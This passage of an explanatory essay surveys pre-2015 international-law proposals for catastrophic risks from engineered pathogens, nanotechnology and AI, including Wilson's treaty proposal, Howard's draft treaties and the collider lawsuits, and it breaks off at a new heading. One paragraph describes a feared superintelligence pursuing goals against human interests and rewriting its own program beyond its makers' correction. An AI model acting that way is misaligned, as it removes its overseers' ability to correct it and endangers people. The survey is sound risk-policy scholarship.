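# International-law proposals for existential risks from emerging technologies before 2015

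## What was being proposed, and what can a treaty do?

Between 2000 and 2014, a few lawyers, arms-control writers and technologists argued that international law should govern technologies that might cause a worldwide catastrophe. They were concerned about self-copying machines built atom by atom, engineered viruses and, in a few texts, artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people. They proposed measures ranging from outright bans to codes of conduct for scientists. Bill Joy's magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) started much of the debate. The fullest early text to cover AI was *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, published in the Virginia Environmental Law Journal in 2013. Its author, Grant Wilson, was a law graduate working with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research organisation.

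These writers feared machines that mostly did not exist, so they were urging governments to accept limits on promising research before anyone had shown the harm. They were also relying on international law, which has almost no means of imposing a rule on a government that refuses it.

### How states make international law

There is no world parliament, so states make international law themselves, mostly by agreeing to it. The standard list of its sources is Article 38 of the statute of the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations (UN). The court's judges must apply treaties, international custom and general principles of law, and may use earlier judgments and scholars' writings as secondary aids. The wording dates back to 1920 (International Court of Justice, 2019). Crawford notes in *Sources of International Law* that the scattered sources reflect how decentralised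 the law-making is.

A treaty is a written agreement between states. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets the rules for making one. Negotiators first adopt a text, at a conference usually by a two-thirds vote, but this does not bind any state. A state becomes a party only once it has consented to be bound and the treaty has entered into force. States often consent by signing the treaty and then ratifying it, which is a separate formal act of acceptance. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Parties must carry out their obligations in good faith, but unless the treaty forbids it, a state may attach a reservation exempting itself from particular provisions, so long as the exemption is compatible with the treaty's purpose. Many treaties also let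 a party leave.

A treaty creates no obligations for a state that stays out. Nor can the parties bully a reluctant government into joining, since a treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force is void. For many subjects an absent state is a nuisance. For a technology that one laboratory could misuse with worldwide effect, it may defeat the purpose. Wilson (2012), in *Emerging Technologies*, gives the example of Richard Seed, a physicist who threatened to clone a human being in Mexico or Japan if the United States outlawed the practice at home. He also points to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which the United States never ratified although it produced 17.9 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. (Wilson goes too far when he writes that the United States ratified none of the treaties touching bioengineering. It stayed out of the Convention on Biological Diversity,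 but it ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975.)

Customary law, which consists of what states generally do and accept as law, can reach further than a treaty. A treaty rule can become custom and so bind states that never joined the treaty. But custom develops from state practice, and in 2000 or 2013 no state had any practice concerning superintelligent machines or self-copying nanomachines that could have produced a rule.

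Soft law consists of codes, declarations and standards that carry no legal obligation. *Setting Global Norms* (2022) places the UN's work on a spectrum from binding treaties to unreachable goals such as "a world free of drugs". Most UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations to governments. States may find such texts easier to accept than a treaty because a government that ignores them breaks no law.

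No world regulator exists to enforce such a treaty. The UN Security Council can take enforcement action against a state, but according to Duke Law's *United Nations* guide, a substantive decision needs nine of its fifteen votes and the concurrence of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any of these five can therefore block action against itself or an ally. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states, and only where they have accepted its jurisdiction, so nobody can sue a company or a university laboratory there. A treaty can oblige each party to pass and enforce national laws on the laboratories and firms in its territory, and it can create an international body to monitor compliance.

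### How large a catastrophe?

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. "Serious" is vague, so Wilson borrows a standard from *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. By that standard, an event that killed 10,000 people would not qualify and one that killed 10 million would, but cases in between are undecided. The event must affect several parts of the world but need not affect every country. The Spanish flu pandemic and the two world wars are past examples.

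An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe damage to humanity's future. Every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but some global catastrophic risks are not existential. Wilson gives the example of nanomaterials, which are ordinary substances reduced to extremely fine particles and are already present in sunscreen and paint. If they spread through consumer goods everywhere and then proved highly toxic, they could cause a global catastrophe. Wilson does not count this as an existential risk because it would be unlikely to cause extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future.

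Both definitions depend on the size of the harm and neither sets a minimum probability, so a danger could qualify on the basis of an argument, without evidence from an accident or experiment. The probabilities people gave were personal judgements. Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" but added that people had always accused him of optimism.

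### What the writers feared

Nanotechnology usually means working with matter at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Fears of catastrophe concerned molecular nanotechnology, the projected building of machines atom by atom, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in *Engines of Creation* (1986). One such machine could make only a speck of anything, so designers would want machines that copied themselves until there were enough to do useful work. If the copying failed to stop, the machines might use up living matter as raw material. Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that blew about like pollen and reduced the biosphere to dust in days, an outcome nicknamed "gray goo". Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, quotes Kurzweil's view that engineers could make such an accident unlikely and that hostile use was the bigger danger. Others thought runaway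 copying very improbable and feared an arms race in nanotechnology weapons that inspectors could hardly detect. When Wilson wrote, machines of this kind existed only in computer models.

Wilson treats bioengineering as the only one of the three fields that posed an immediate risk. Researchers in Australia who were trying to make mice sterile had instead produced a mousepox virus with a fatality rate of 100 percent. By 2012 a private customer could order custom DNA online for a few thousand dollars, in strands long enough for certain viruses. A dangerous organism might escape from a laboratory, be stolen, or be built by a terrorist. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a laboratory and killed a woman who worked on the floor above, and the SARS virus later escaped from high-security laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China. None of these escapes came near the 10-million mark, but Wilson worried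 that an engineered organism could be both deadlier and more contagious than anything that had escaped before.

The fear about AI rests on an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task, including designing machines, could produce a successor better than itself, which could then do the same. The process might begin with general AI, able to do most intellectual tasks a human can, and end in superintelligence, far beyond human ability. Wilson thought such a system might malfunction, pursue a programmed goal that conflicted with human interests, or compete with people for scarce resources. If it could rewrite its own program, its makers would struggle to predict or correct it. Some researchers hoped to build in moral values from the start, an approach called "Friendly AI", but Wilson doubted that every developer would comply.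 He accepted that the AI of his day was nowhere near the dangerous level, but cited signs of progress, including IBM's Watson, which had beaten former champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy*, and a Google car that had driven itself for 140,000 miles. His sources disagreed on timing. Kurzweil expected human-level machines by the end of the 2020s, while the biologist Denis Bray argued that the biochemistry of living things far outstripped any programmed mind.

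### From Joy's essay to the bird flu experiments

Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and his essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* tied the three fears together. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics share the power of self-replication, so that one machine can become many, while a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large facilities. The new technologies would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within the reach of small groups and even individuals. They were also being developed by companies for profit, whereas governments had developed the bomb in secret.

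Joy then considered ways to avoid the danger. Colonising space would leave most people behind and might carry the danger along. Drexler had suggested a defensive shield that would act as an artificial immune system for the biosphere, but Joy thought it could damage the biosphere itself. That left "relinquishment", which he explained as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which had turned renunciation into law. He admitted that checking compliance would be much harder for commercial technologies with peaceful uses.

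The essay is more persuasive about access than about timing. Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that would build things atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years, but it has not happened. He also didn't draft a treaty or specify which research would have to stop, which was the hardest legal work. Within months, Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that the technologies were inevitable, and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Howard, who edited the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, sided with Joy in an article that opened with a quotation from Joy's essay and sketched the treaty texts it lacked.

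For a decade the case rested largely on forecasts. In September 2011, the Dutch scientist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air, and had tested it on ferrets. A laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had made a similarly transmissible strain. The natural virus had killed 346 people, about 60 percent of those with reported infections. Wilson acknowledges that this rate is too high because many infections went unreported. The death toll had stayed small because the virus passes poorly from person to person, but the experiments suggested that this could change. Defenders of the work replied that the virus might mutate in the same way in nature, and that scientists needed to study the changes to prepare a remedy.

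Only soft law restricted the work. Guidelines in the United States and Europe recommended laboratories of the highest security level for it, but neither laboratory met that standard or was required to. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US federal committee, advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* not to publish the findings in full. Wilson reports that the journals complied, although the board had no power to compel them, and published the papers later with its support. The advice delayed full publication, but it came from one country's committee after the viruses already existed, and nothing prevented another scientist from releasing similar data.

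Wilson proposed a binding treaty based on the precautionary principle, which holds that states may or must take protective measures while the science of a hazard is still uncertain. He could draw on scattered earlier work. Barry Kellman had written on legal measures against biological terrorism, and George Annas and colleagues had written on a treaty to prohibit human cloning and inheritable genetic changes, in a 2002 article that Wilson dates to 2001. Robert Pinson had examined whether the biological and chemical weapons conventions already prohibited nanotechnology. Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe* covered responses to catastrophic risk in general, and John Steinbruner and colleagues had designed an oversight system for dangerous pathogens.

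| Date | Author | Technology | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Joy | Genetic engineering, nanotechnology, robotics | Relinquishment, with verification |
| 2000 | Kurzweil | Self-replicating technologies | Ethical guidelines and oversight |
| 2001 | Kellman | Biological weapons used by terrorists | Legal measures for prevention |
| 2002 | Annas and colleagues | Human cloning, inheritable genetic changes | Treaty of prohibition |
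| 2002 | Howard | Nanotechnology | "Inner Space Treaty", in two versions |
| 2004 | Pinson | Nanotechnology | Existing weapons conventions |
| 2004 | Posner | Catastrophic risks in general | Range of policy responses |
| 2007 | Steinbruner and colleagues | Dangerous pathogens | Protective oversight system |
| 2012 | Wilson | Bioengineering, geoengineering, nanotechnology, AI | Global treaty with an expert regulatory body |
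| 2013 | Wilson | Bioengineering, nanotechnology, AI | Precautionary treaty with a body of experts |

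## Did existing treaties and courts already cover these technologies?

Wilson looked for gaps in existing law only for bioengineering, the one field he considered an immediate danger. He found plenty of law on it but concluded that none of it was adequate. He set the other two fields aside as "essentially unregulated".

### The biodiversity treaties

The Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) exists mainly to conserve species and ecosystems. Article 8(g) requires each party, as far as possible, to "regulate, manage or control" the risks from the use and release of living modified organisms that are likely to harm biodiversity, while also considering risks to human health. Wilson argues that this duty extends to an engineered virus in a laboratory. The convention does not define a living modified organism, but its later Cartagena Protocol defines one as any organism with a new combination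 of genetic material produced by modern biotechnology. Keeping a virus locked in a laboratory is not a "release", but Wilson thinks it is a "use", since the protocol recognises "contained use".

On this reading, a government that let private laboratories engineer deadly viruses without rules could be in breach. But Article 8(g) does not specify what the rules must be. It has no requirements for laboratory security, staff training or monitoring, so a government could comply while doing very little. The duty also applies only to organisms likely to damage the environment in ways that could affect biodiversity, a limit Wilson does not mention. An engineered bird flu would probably be covered, since it kills birds, but a virus that killed only people might not be.

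The Cartagena Protocol (2000) adds detail, mostly about trade. Many of its rules on handling and risk assessment concern organisms that cross a border, while a laboratory accident begins inside one country. If an organism escapes and may spread abroad, Article 17 requires the government to notify the states it could affect, which may help them prepare but does not prevent the escape. The protocol also leaves each government to decide which risks are acceptable. According to official guidance on the protocol, politicians typically make this decision, and it varies from country to country. Wilson's example is genetically modified crops, which farmers in the United States, Argentina and Canada grew widely while European countries and Japan resisted them. The world can tolerate that disagreement about crops, but if countries disagreed about a contagious virus, the most permissive one would expose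 all the others to the risk it accepted.

Wilson overstates how far the protocol is limited to trade, though. He quotes Article 4 as covering the "transboundary development, handling, transport, use, transfer and release" of organisms, and argues that "transboundary" applies to every activity in the list. Article 4 refers to "transboundary movement, transit, handling and use". The longer list comes from Article 2(2), which does not contain the word "transboundary" and requires parties to ensure that people develop and handle modified organisms in a way that prevents or reduces risks to biodiversity. The protocol therefore contains a general duty that applies to domestic laboratories, although that duty is no more specific than Article 8(g).

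A supplementary protocol on liability, agreed at Nagoya in 2010, requires whoever controls a modified organism to respond to the damage it causes, and to act beforehand if there is a "significant likelihood" of damage. Wilson objects that a catastrophic risk usually has a low probability, so the preventive requirement would rarely apply, and that redress comes too late. Only the Czech Republic and Latvia had joined when he wrote, and the protocol did not enter into force until 2018. The United States, which has some of the world's most advanced bioengineering, has joined none of these three agreements.

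### The Biological Weapons Convention and the problem of purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Legality therefore depends on why someone makes the agent. Scientists who make a virus more contagious to prepare a remedy have a peaceful purpose, even if the resulting virus is very dangerous.

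Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to help anyone acquire biological weapons, even indirectly, and Wilson considers whether it might cover the publication of research that a terrorist could use. But Article X protects the exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes. The parties called for laws on laboratory safety and security in 2006, and for voluntary standards and codes of conduct in 2011, but neither call was binding. The convention also has no verification system. Wilson counted 165 parties (there are now more than 180) and feared that dangerous work could move to a country outside the convention. He does not mention UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges all states, including those outside the convention, to outlaw the acquisition of biological weapons by terrorists and other private groups. The resolution helps address deliberate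 misuse in those countries, but does much less about accidents in legitimate research.

The peaceful-purpose exemption is hard to remove because bioengineering is dual use. Baum and Wilson (2013), in *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, point out that the field has produced insulin and a hepatitis B vaccine as well as the Soviet Union's antibiotic-resistant anthrax. It might also reduce other catastrophic risks, for instance through algae that turn carbon dioxide into fuel. They would therefore judge research largely by its net effect on global catastrophic risk. They give this risk so much weight because, if every person counts equally, whenever and wherever they live, a catastrophe that permanently ended civilisation would be worse than almost anything else, since it would also deprive future generations of their lives. They acknowledge that some moral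 theories reject this conclusion.

Their legal findings match Wilson's, but they are franker about how hard it would be to fill the gap. They want every country to join a treaty, but recognise that governments are tired of negotiating treaties. They suggest that soft law or a new international organisation might have to come first. Even a universal treaty would leave some danger. They write that only "the most intrusive surveillance regime" might be able to monitor every decision by every researcher, and that such a regime could itself lead to a global catastrophe.

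### Changes to the human genome

Wilson also examines the law on inheritable genetic changes in people, which some writers feared could endanger humanity as a species. The strictest rule he found is in the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine (1997). Article 13 allows changes to a person's genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to alter the genes of descendants. This prohibition is binding, and the convention's explanatory report refers to the danger to the human species. But by Wilson's count only 29 of the Council's 47 member states had joined, and outside Europe there was nothing comparable, mostly just soft law such as the UN's 1997 declaration on the human genome.

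Wilson also considers the political theorist Francis Fukuyama's suggestion that re-engineering human nature could be a crime against humanity. The statute of the International Criminal Court limits such crimes to acts that form part of an attack "directed against any civilian population". A scientist trying to improve a child's health or abilities is not attacking anyone, so Wilson is surely right to reject the idea.

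### Could weapons law reach nanotechnology?

In 2004, Robert Pinson published an article titled *Is Nanotechnology Prohibited by the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions?* He was concerned that advanced nanotechnology could assemble new biological or chemical compounds for use as weapons and so set off an arms race. Wilson draws on him for the warning that if only some states banned the technology, "rogue states" would have a monopoly. But Wilson calls nanotechnology essentially unregulated without addressing whether the two conventions already prohibit it, and Baum does not address that question either.

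Whether the wording of the biological and chemical weapons conventions covers a device depends largely on how the device causes harm. The bans would apply to anthrax or nerve gas made for a weapon, even if someone used nanotechnology to make it. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any chemical that can kill or injure through its chemical action on living processes, which could include a toxic nanoparticle. A self-copying machine that tore cells apart mechanically would be harder to fit into either treaty, since it is not obviously a biological agent and its effect is not obviously chemical. Both treaties also permit peaceful work, so neither would have stopped a company from trying to build a molecular assembler.

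Extending the chemical convention had a practical appeal because it already had an inspection system. In a post titled *Nanoweapons = chemical weapons?*, the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, asked whether it would be easier to classify nanotechnology weapons as "(large)" chemical weapons than to negotiate a new treaty. The question was still open years later, when the campaign group Article 36 (2020) urged states to work with the bodies for both conventions so that the appropriate regime would cover nanomaterials.

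Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether any new weapon they develop would be lawful to use. That duty covers weapons based on nanotechnology or AI. Treaty law therefore provides some regulation of weapons in these two fields, but leaves civilian research essentially unregulated.

### The duty not to harm other states

A larger omission from Wilson's survey is the customary rule that a state must take care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm to other states. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, arbitrators applied this rule to fumes from a Canadian smelter that had damaged farmland in the United States. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 1996 that the duty to respect other states' environment is part of international law. The duty binds states without a treaty and applies to any technology.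 Wilson analyses Article 8 of the Convention on Biological Diversity, but Article 3 of the same convention restates the duty.

The duty to prevent harm across borders also appears to apply to Wilson's subject. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, completed draft articles on this duty. The risks they cover include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which describes an escaped pandemic virus well. Wilson's statement that any country is "more or less free" to develop these technologies is therefore wrong as a description of the law. According to a 2025 argument, the same duty already obliges states to regulate AI.

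The omission matters less for his practical conclusion. The duty is one of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable precautions but not to guarantee that no harm will occur. Neither the duty nor Article 8(g) specifies what grade of laboratory is reasonable for an engineered virus. If nobody has yet demonstrated the hazard, a government can also argue that the harm was not foreseeable. Another state that wanted to stop the activity would still have to find a court with jurisdiction.

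### The collider in court

Some people tried going to court over fears that the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs this particle accelerator in a 27-kilometre ring beneath the French-Swiss border. Opponents feared that its collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet" that would convert all ordinary matter into strangelets. CERN answered in *The safety of the LHC* that cosmic rays routinely produce higher-energy collisions in nature.

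All the lawsuits failed. Wilson calls this a failure of the legal system and concludes that courts are not equipped to handle improbable but catastrophic risks. His account relies partly on press reports and an interview, and the rulings are more complicated than it suggests.

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii in March 2008 over CERN's collider, relying on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of a "major Federal action" before taking it. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) notes that even a victory would only have forced a pause while officials wrote the study. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case that September in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008). It held that the collider was not a major federal action because the United States had contributed $531 million of the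 $5.84 billion construction cost and had only a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's council. Judge Helen Gillmor also dismissed claims based on Europe's precautionary principle because the United States had never made it part of domestic law.

Gillmor expressly declined to decide whether the plaintiffs had standing, which requires that a person who sues has suffered or faces an injury that the court can remedy. Wilson incorrectly reports that she denied them standing. The issue decided the case only on appeal, in the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). The three appeal judges held that Wagner had alleged only "potential adverse consequences" and that a speculative fear was not an injury. Wilson infers that catastrophic risks are "nearly impossible to challenge" in US courts.

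The case cannot support that much. The judges added that the US government did not control CERN, so its failure to write an environmental study could not cause the Earth's destruction, and an order against the government would not stop the collider. The plaintiffs had also never properly served CERN, so they would have lost even with perfect proof of the danger. The ruling was also an unpublished memorandum, which generally does not bind later courts.

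Wilson had some reason to worry about the trend. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the US Supreme Court refused to let environmental groups sue on the basis of a statistical likelihood of harm. Mank (2010) expected the decision to have its greatest effect in the Ninth Circuit, which had been more generous to plaintiffs in cases about official procedure. Yet in February 2012 the Ninth Circuit did consider an unlikely disaster in *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy*. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, the judges reviewed the department's study of a planned high-security biology laboratory in California, including the chance that a terrorist might steal and release a pathogen, and ruled for the government. The department was the right defendant because it was responsible for the laboratory, and pathogens were known to exist. But the judges were deciding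 only whether officials had studied the risk properly, not whether the laboratory was safe enough to build.

Gabriele Schröter asked the German courts to make the government use its CERN membership to limit the collider to energies that older machines had already reached. The Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), refused to take up her complaint. The press report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the court's finding that she could not give "a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen. Wilson also reports that the judges found the theories unsubstantiated.

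The judges also held that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Wilson leaves out this principle, which undercuts his complaint that courts ignore the size of the harm. If a scientific project might have apocalyptic consequences, current science must "practically exclude" them. If experts seriously discuss a way that catastrophe could occur, or cannot entirely rule one out, the state must take precautions and refrain from contributing to the risk.

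Schröter lost because she had not shown such a route. Parts of her theory were unpublished and not worked out even in outline, and she wanted the government to disprove the danger before she had made a case for it. The judges feared that if an imagined disaster only had to be large enough, anyone could stop any research by inventing one. They left the government to assess disputed science and said courts should check only that it had done so responsibly. Her main suit continued until October 2012, when she lost again, as AFP (2012) reported in *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*. The appeal court in Münster relied on CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

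Wilson makes other mistakes about the European cases. He describes Schröter as a biochemist with over 300 papers, known to some as the "father of Chaos theory". That description fits Otto Rössler, another opponent of the collider, whose interview Wilson cites. Wilson says the Constitutional Court recommended a conference on the collider's safety, but the ruling contains no such recommendation, and the Rössler interview took place in 2008, well before the ruling. He also lists a refusal by an "International Security Court", but no tribunal of that name exists.

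Johnson's criticism is stronger for the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which rejected a request from the collider's opponents in a brief e-mail without giving reasons. Johnson, who obtained the e-mail, describes the request as one for "interim measures", an emergency order to halt the collider while the case continued. The unexplained refusal does not show what the judges thought of the danger. A Swiss court did not consider the danger either, because CERN's treaty with Switzerland gives it immunity from lawsuits there.

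Johnson argues that US courts have the power to stop a danger before it hurts anyone. His best precedent is a Kentucky case that began during the Second World War and was decided on appeal in 1946. A railway sued to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that supported its mine, because the mountainside might then slide onto the track. The trial judge refused to stop the company, thinking a slide was unlikely to hit a passing train. The appeal judges wrote that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds", and overruled him.

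But everyone in Kentucky knew that mountains could slide. The German judges made a similar point when they distinguished the collider case from their earlier rulings on nuclear power, in which nobody had disputed that radioactivity was deadly. Courts seem able to deal with an unlikely accident involving a recognised danger, but they have much more trouble when experts dispute whether the danger exists. An engineered flu virus would therefore be easier for them to deal with than self-copying nanomachines or superintelligence as they stood in 2010, which would have raised the same difficulty as the black hole.

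Johnson explains why a US judge would struggle even with the right defendant and a full hearing. A court deciding on an emergency order may compare the hardship to each side, and no delay to physics could outweigh the loss of the Earth. The decision then depends on whether the plaintiffs have raised a serious question, and a judge who cannot follow the physics cannot decide that. Under the Supreme Court's guidelines for scientific evidence, judges consider whether an expert's theory is testable, but the only real test would be to run the machine. The judge also has no neutral expert to consult, since every physicist fears either for their career or for the planet.

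He proposes that judges examine the scientists' work from the outside, asking whether the theory might rest on faulty foundations, whether the researchers might have made errors, and whether credulity or bias might have affected their conclusions. Wilson also complained of bias, because almost all the safety reports came from CERN's own scientists, but CERN describes the 2003 group as independent. A judge could investigate that disagreement without understanding particle physics, by asking who appointed and paid the reviewers.

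## Which proposals would have banned a technology?

Existing treaties restricted weapons but not most civilian research, so limiting the research itself required new rules. Several writers proposed them between 2002 and 2006, but they disagreed about what to forbid: all work in a field, one particular act, the release of finished products, or a list of weapons. A broad ban leaves fewer loopholes, but it stops more useful work and gives more governments a reason to reject it.

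### Howard's two treaties for "inner space"

Howard drafted two versions of his Inner Space Treaty in an appendix to his 2002 article, and offered them only to start a debate. Version A permits peaceful nanotechnology and forbids weapons. He adapted it from the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from orbit and reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes. He replaced "outer space" with "inner space", meaning the world of atoms and molecules, and printed the original wording beneath each treaty article for comparison.

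Some articles of the 1967 space treaty adapt well. In Article IV, states promise not to place weapons of mass destruction in orbit. In Howard's version, they promise not to develop, test or deploy atomically engineered objects that carry such weapons, or any other nanotechnological weapon. Howard's ban goes further because it covers making a weapon as well as where a state may put it. Article V of the original requires states to report anything they discover in space that could endanger astronauts. Howard widened this to nanotechnological dangers to "life or health in any environment", so states would have to report escaped machines anywhere in the world.

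The article on consultation adapts badly to nanotechnology. A state planning a space experiment must first consult other governments if the experiment might interfere with their activities in space. That makes sense in orbit, where other countries' spacecraft are among the things most at risk. Howard's version requires consultation if an experiment might interfere with other states' *nanotechnological* activities, so a government whose experiment might kill people abroad would have no duty to consult unless it might also disrupt someone else's nanotechnology. Under the same article, states must still avoid "harmful contamination" of any environment. Article I is even odder, because it grants all states "free access to all areas of the nanosphere". Nobody owns outer space, but this access would cover the atoms in everything, including other people's laboratories.

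Howard himself saw a further weakness in Version A, which keeps the space treaty's rule that governments must authorise and continuously supervise private activity. In 1967 only a handful of governments could launch anything into space, but nanotechnology would involve far more facilities, of more varied kinds, much like advanced biochemistry. Governments would have to license every firm and university laboratory in the field. He suggested borrowing language from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which tells governments how to apply its rules at home. He also asked who would decide whether work was defensive or offensive. The US Army had just given the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $50 million to develop nanotechnology for soldiers, including armour to deflect bullets. Version A does not define a weapon, so it does not settle whether such armour would be legal.

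Version B avoids that problem by banning all nanotechnological engineering, with no exception for medicine or basic research. Its parties would refrain "under any circumstances" from engaging in, supporting or encouraging it, and an international organisation would police the ban. The preamble calls such engineering "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", a phrase the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi used in 1949 to oppose the hydrogen bomb. In a footnote, Howard accepted that the same reasoning would abolish nuclear power and nuclear research too, since they also break into the atom.

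He held that a treaty could follow either approach but not combine them, because they start from opposite views of the danger. One view is that the danger lies in what hostile people might do with the technology, so governments can share peaceful research and ban misuse. Version A therefore guarantees freedom of investigation and requires states to encourage cooperation. The other view is that the technology itself is the danger, so cooperation spreads the knowledge that makes a catastrophe possible. According to the preamble to Version B, regulation cannot prevent dangerous expertise from accumulating.

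That explains well why the two drafts conflict, but it does not rule out a compromise. A treaty could ban self-copying machines and permit stronger materials. Howard's choice is unavoidable only if all nanotechnology leads towards the catastrophe, and he did not show that it does. Version B also does not define what it prohibits. The dictionary definition he quotes covers technology with tolerances below 100 nanometres, and chip makers were already working close to that scale. Chemists had always rearranged molecules. Read literally, Version B might have shut down much of the electronics and drug industries.

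Howard expected governments to prefer regulation because they had so much money at stake. The US Congress had voted $604.4 million for nanotechnology research in the 2002 budget year alone. He thought early negotiations on either version were unrealistic, but warned that by the time the danger was clear, it might be too late to control it.

### A treaty to protect the human species

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the lawyers Annas, Andrews and Isasi proposed a much narrower ban. Their draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species would require governments to outlaw starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo or reproductive cells deliberately altered in a way that could be inherited. Scientists could still study human genes and, where national law allowed it, clone embryos for research, because the ban applied only to attempts to produce a child.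 States could not attach reservations to the convention.

The article's survey of national laws shows that even a narrow ban needs careful wording. British politicians believed that a 1990 law on fertility treatment already prevented human cloning, but the law defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation. Cloning puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg, without fertilisation. A campaign group pointed this out in court and won in November 2001. Parliament passed a new ban two weeks later, and a higher court then decided that the old law had covered cloning. Spain and two Australian states had banned the creation of genetically "identical" people, but a clone is not quite identical because it usually inherits a little DNA from the woman who supplied the egg. The draft convention names the usual cloning method and adds "any other cloning technique".

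Annas and colleagues cared most about who should decide whether to alter the human species. They argued that no scientist or company has the right to redesign humanity, just as none has the right to design a lethal virus. Because such a change affects everyone, they thought a body representing everyone on the planet should make the choice democratically. They admitted that the United Nations was the only existing candidate. It would be a poor substitute for global democracy because it represents governments, many of them unelected.

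They argued that adopting a ban now would shift the burden of proof rather than pre-empt that decision. People who wanted to carry out the banned activity would first have to persuade the public to change the law, instead of the public having to show that the activity was harmful. One country could not achieve this alone, because scientists and laboratories can move abroad.

They gave two main reasons for thinking the matter so serious. The first was safety. In animals, only 3 to 5 percent of cloning attempts led to a successful pregnancy, and about a third of the offspring died shortly before or after birth. They thought this alone justified the treaty. The second reason was meant to hold even if cloning became safe, which would weaken the first. They predicted that cloning would lead to attempts to make "better" children, and that success would eventually produce a new human species. The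 new species might enslave or slaughter existing humans, or existing humans might strike first. They therefore called such experiments "potential weapons of mass destruction".

The evidence for the second argument is much weaker. That argument holds only if the enhancement works, the enhanced people form a separate group over generations, and the two groups become violent toward each other. People have committed genocide over smaller differences, but that does not make the first two steps likely.

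The infertility specialist Severino Antinori argued that cloning was justified because it would give sterile men a genetically related child. Annas and colleagues replied that he was ignoring the women who would carry the pregnancies and the children who would be the experiment's subjects. They added that the clone of a man born sterile would also be sterile, and that a doctor who considers sterility tragic enough to justify cloning should not deliberately inflict it on a child.

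Others doubted that a ban was possible or necessary. The biologist Lee Silver thought that parents would pay for any genetic advantage they could buy, until humanity split into the "GenRich" and the "naturals". Gregory Stock, who favoured genetic enhancement, predicted that countries would break any treaty to capture the market. The science writer Colin Tudge hoped that most people would simply reject the technology. Annas and colleagues thought the question too serious to leave to instinct, and pointed out that governments around the world already condemned human cloning, which made it a good place to start cooperating. This is a fair reply about cloning, which few people wanted, but it does not answer Stock's objection about enhancement, for which demand might be high.

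Governments then failed to agree even on cloning. France and Germany had proposed a treaty at the UN, but in November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the discussion, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). Governments disagreed mainly about whether to also ban cloning embryos for research, a question Annas and colleagues had left to each country. In February 2005 the committee narrowly approved a non-binding declaration, and one diplomat called its wording intentionally ambiguous, as McCook reported in *UN bans reproductive cloning*.

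Their point about national laws has held up better. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) reports that more than 50 countries restrict inheritable changes, but China had only non-binding guidelines in 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies.

### Approval before release

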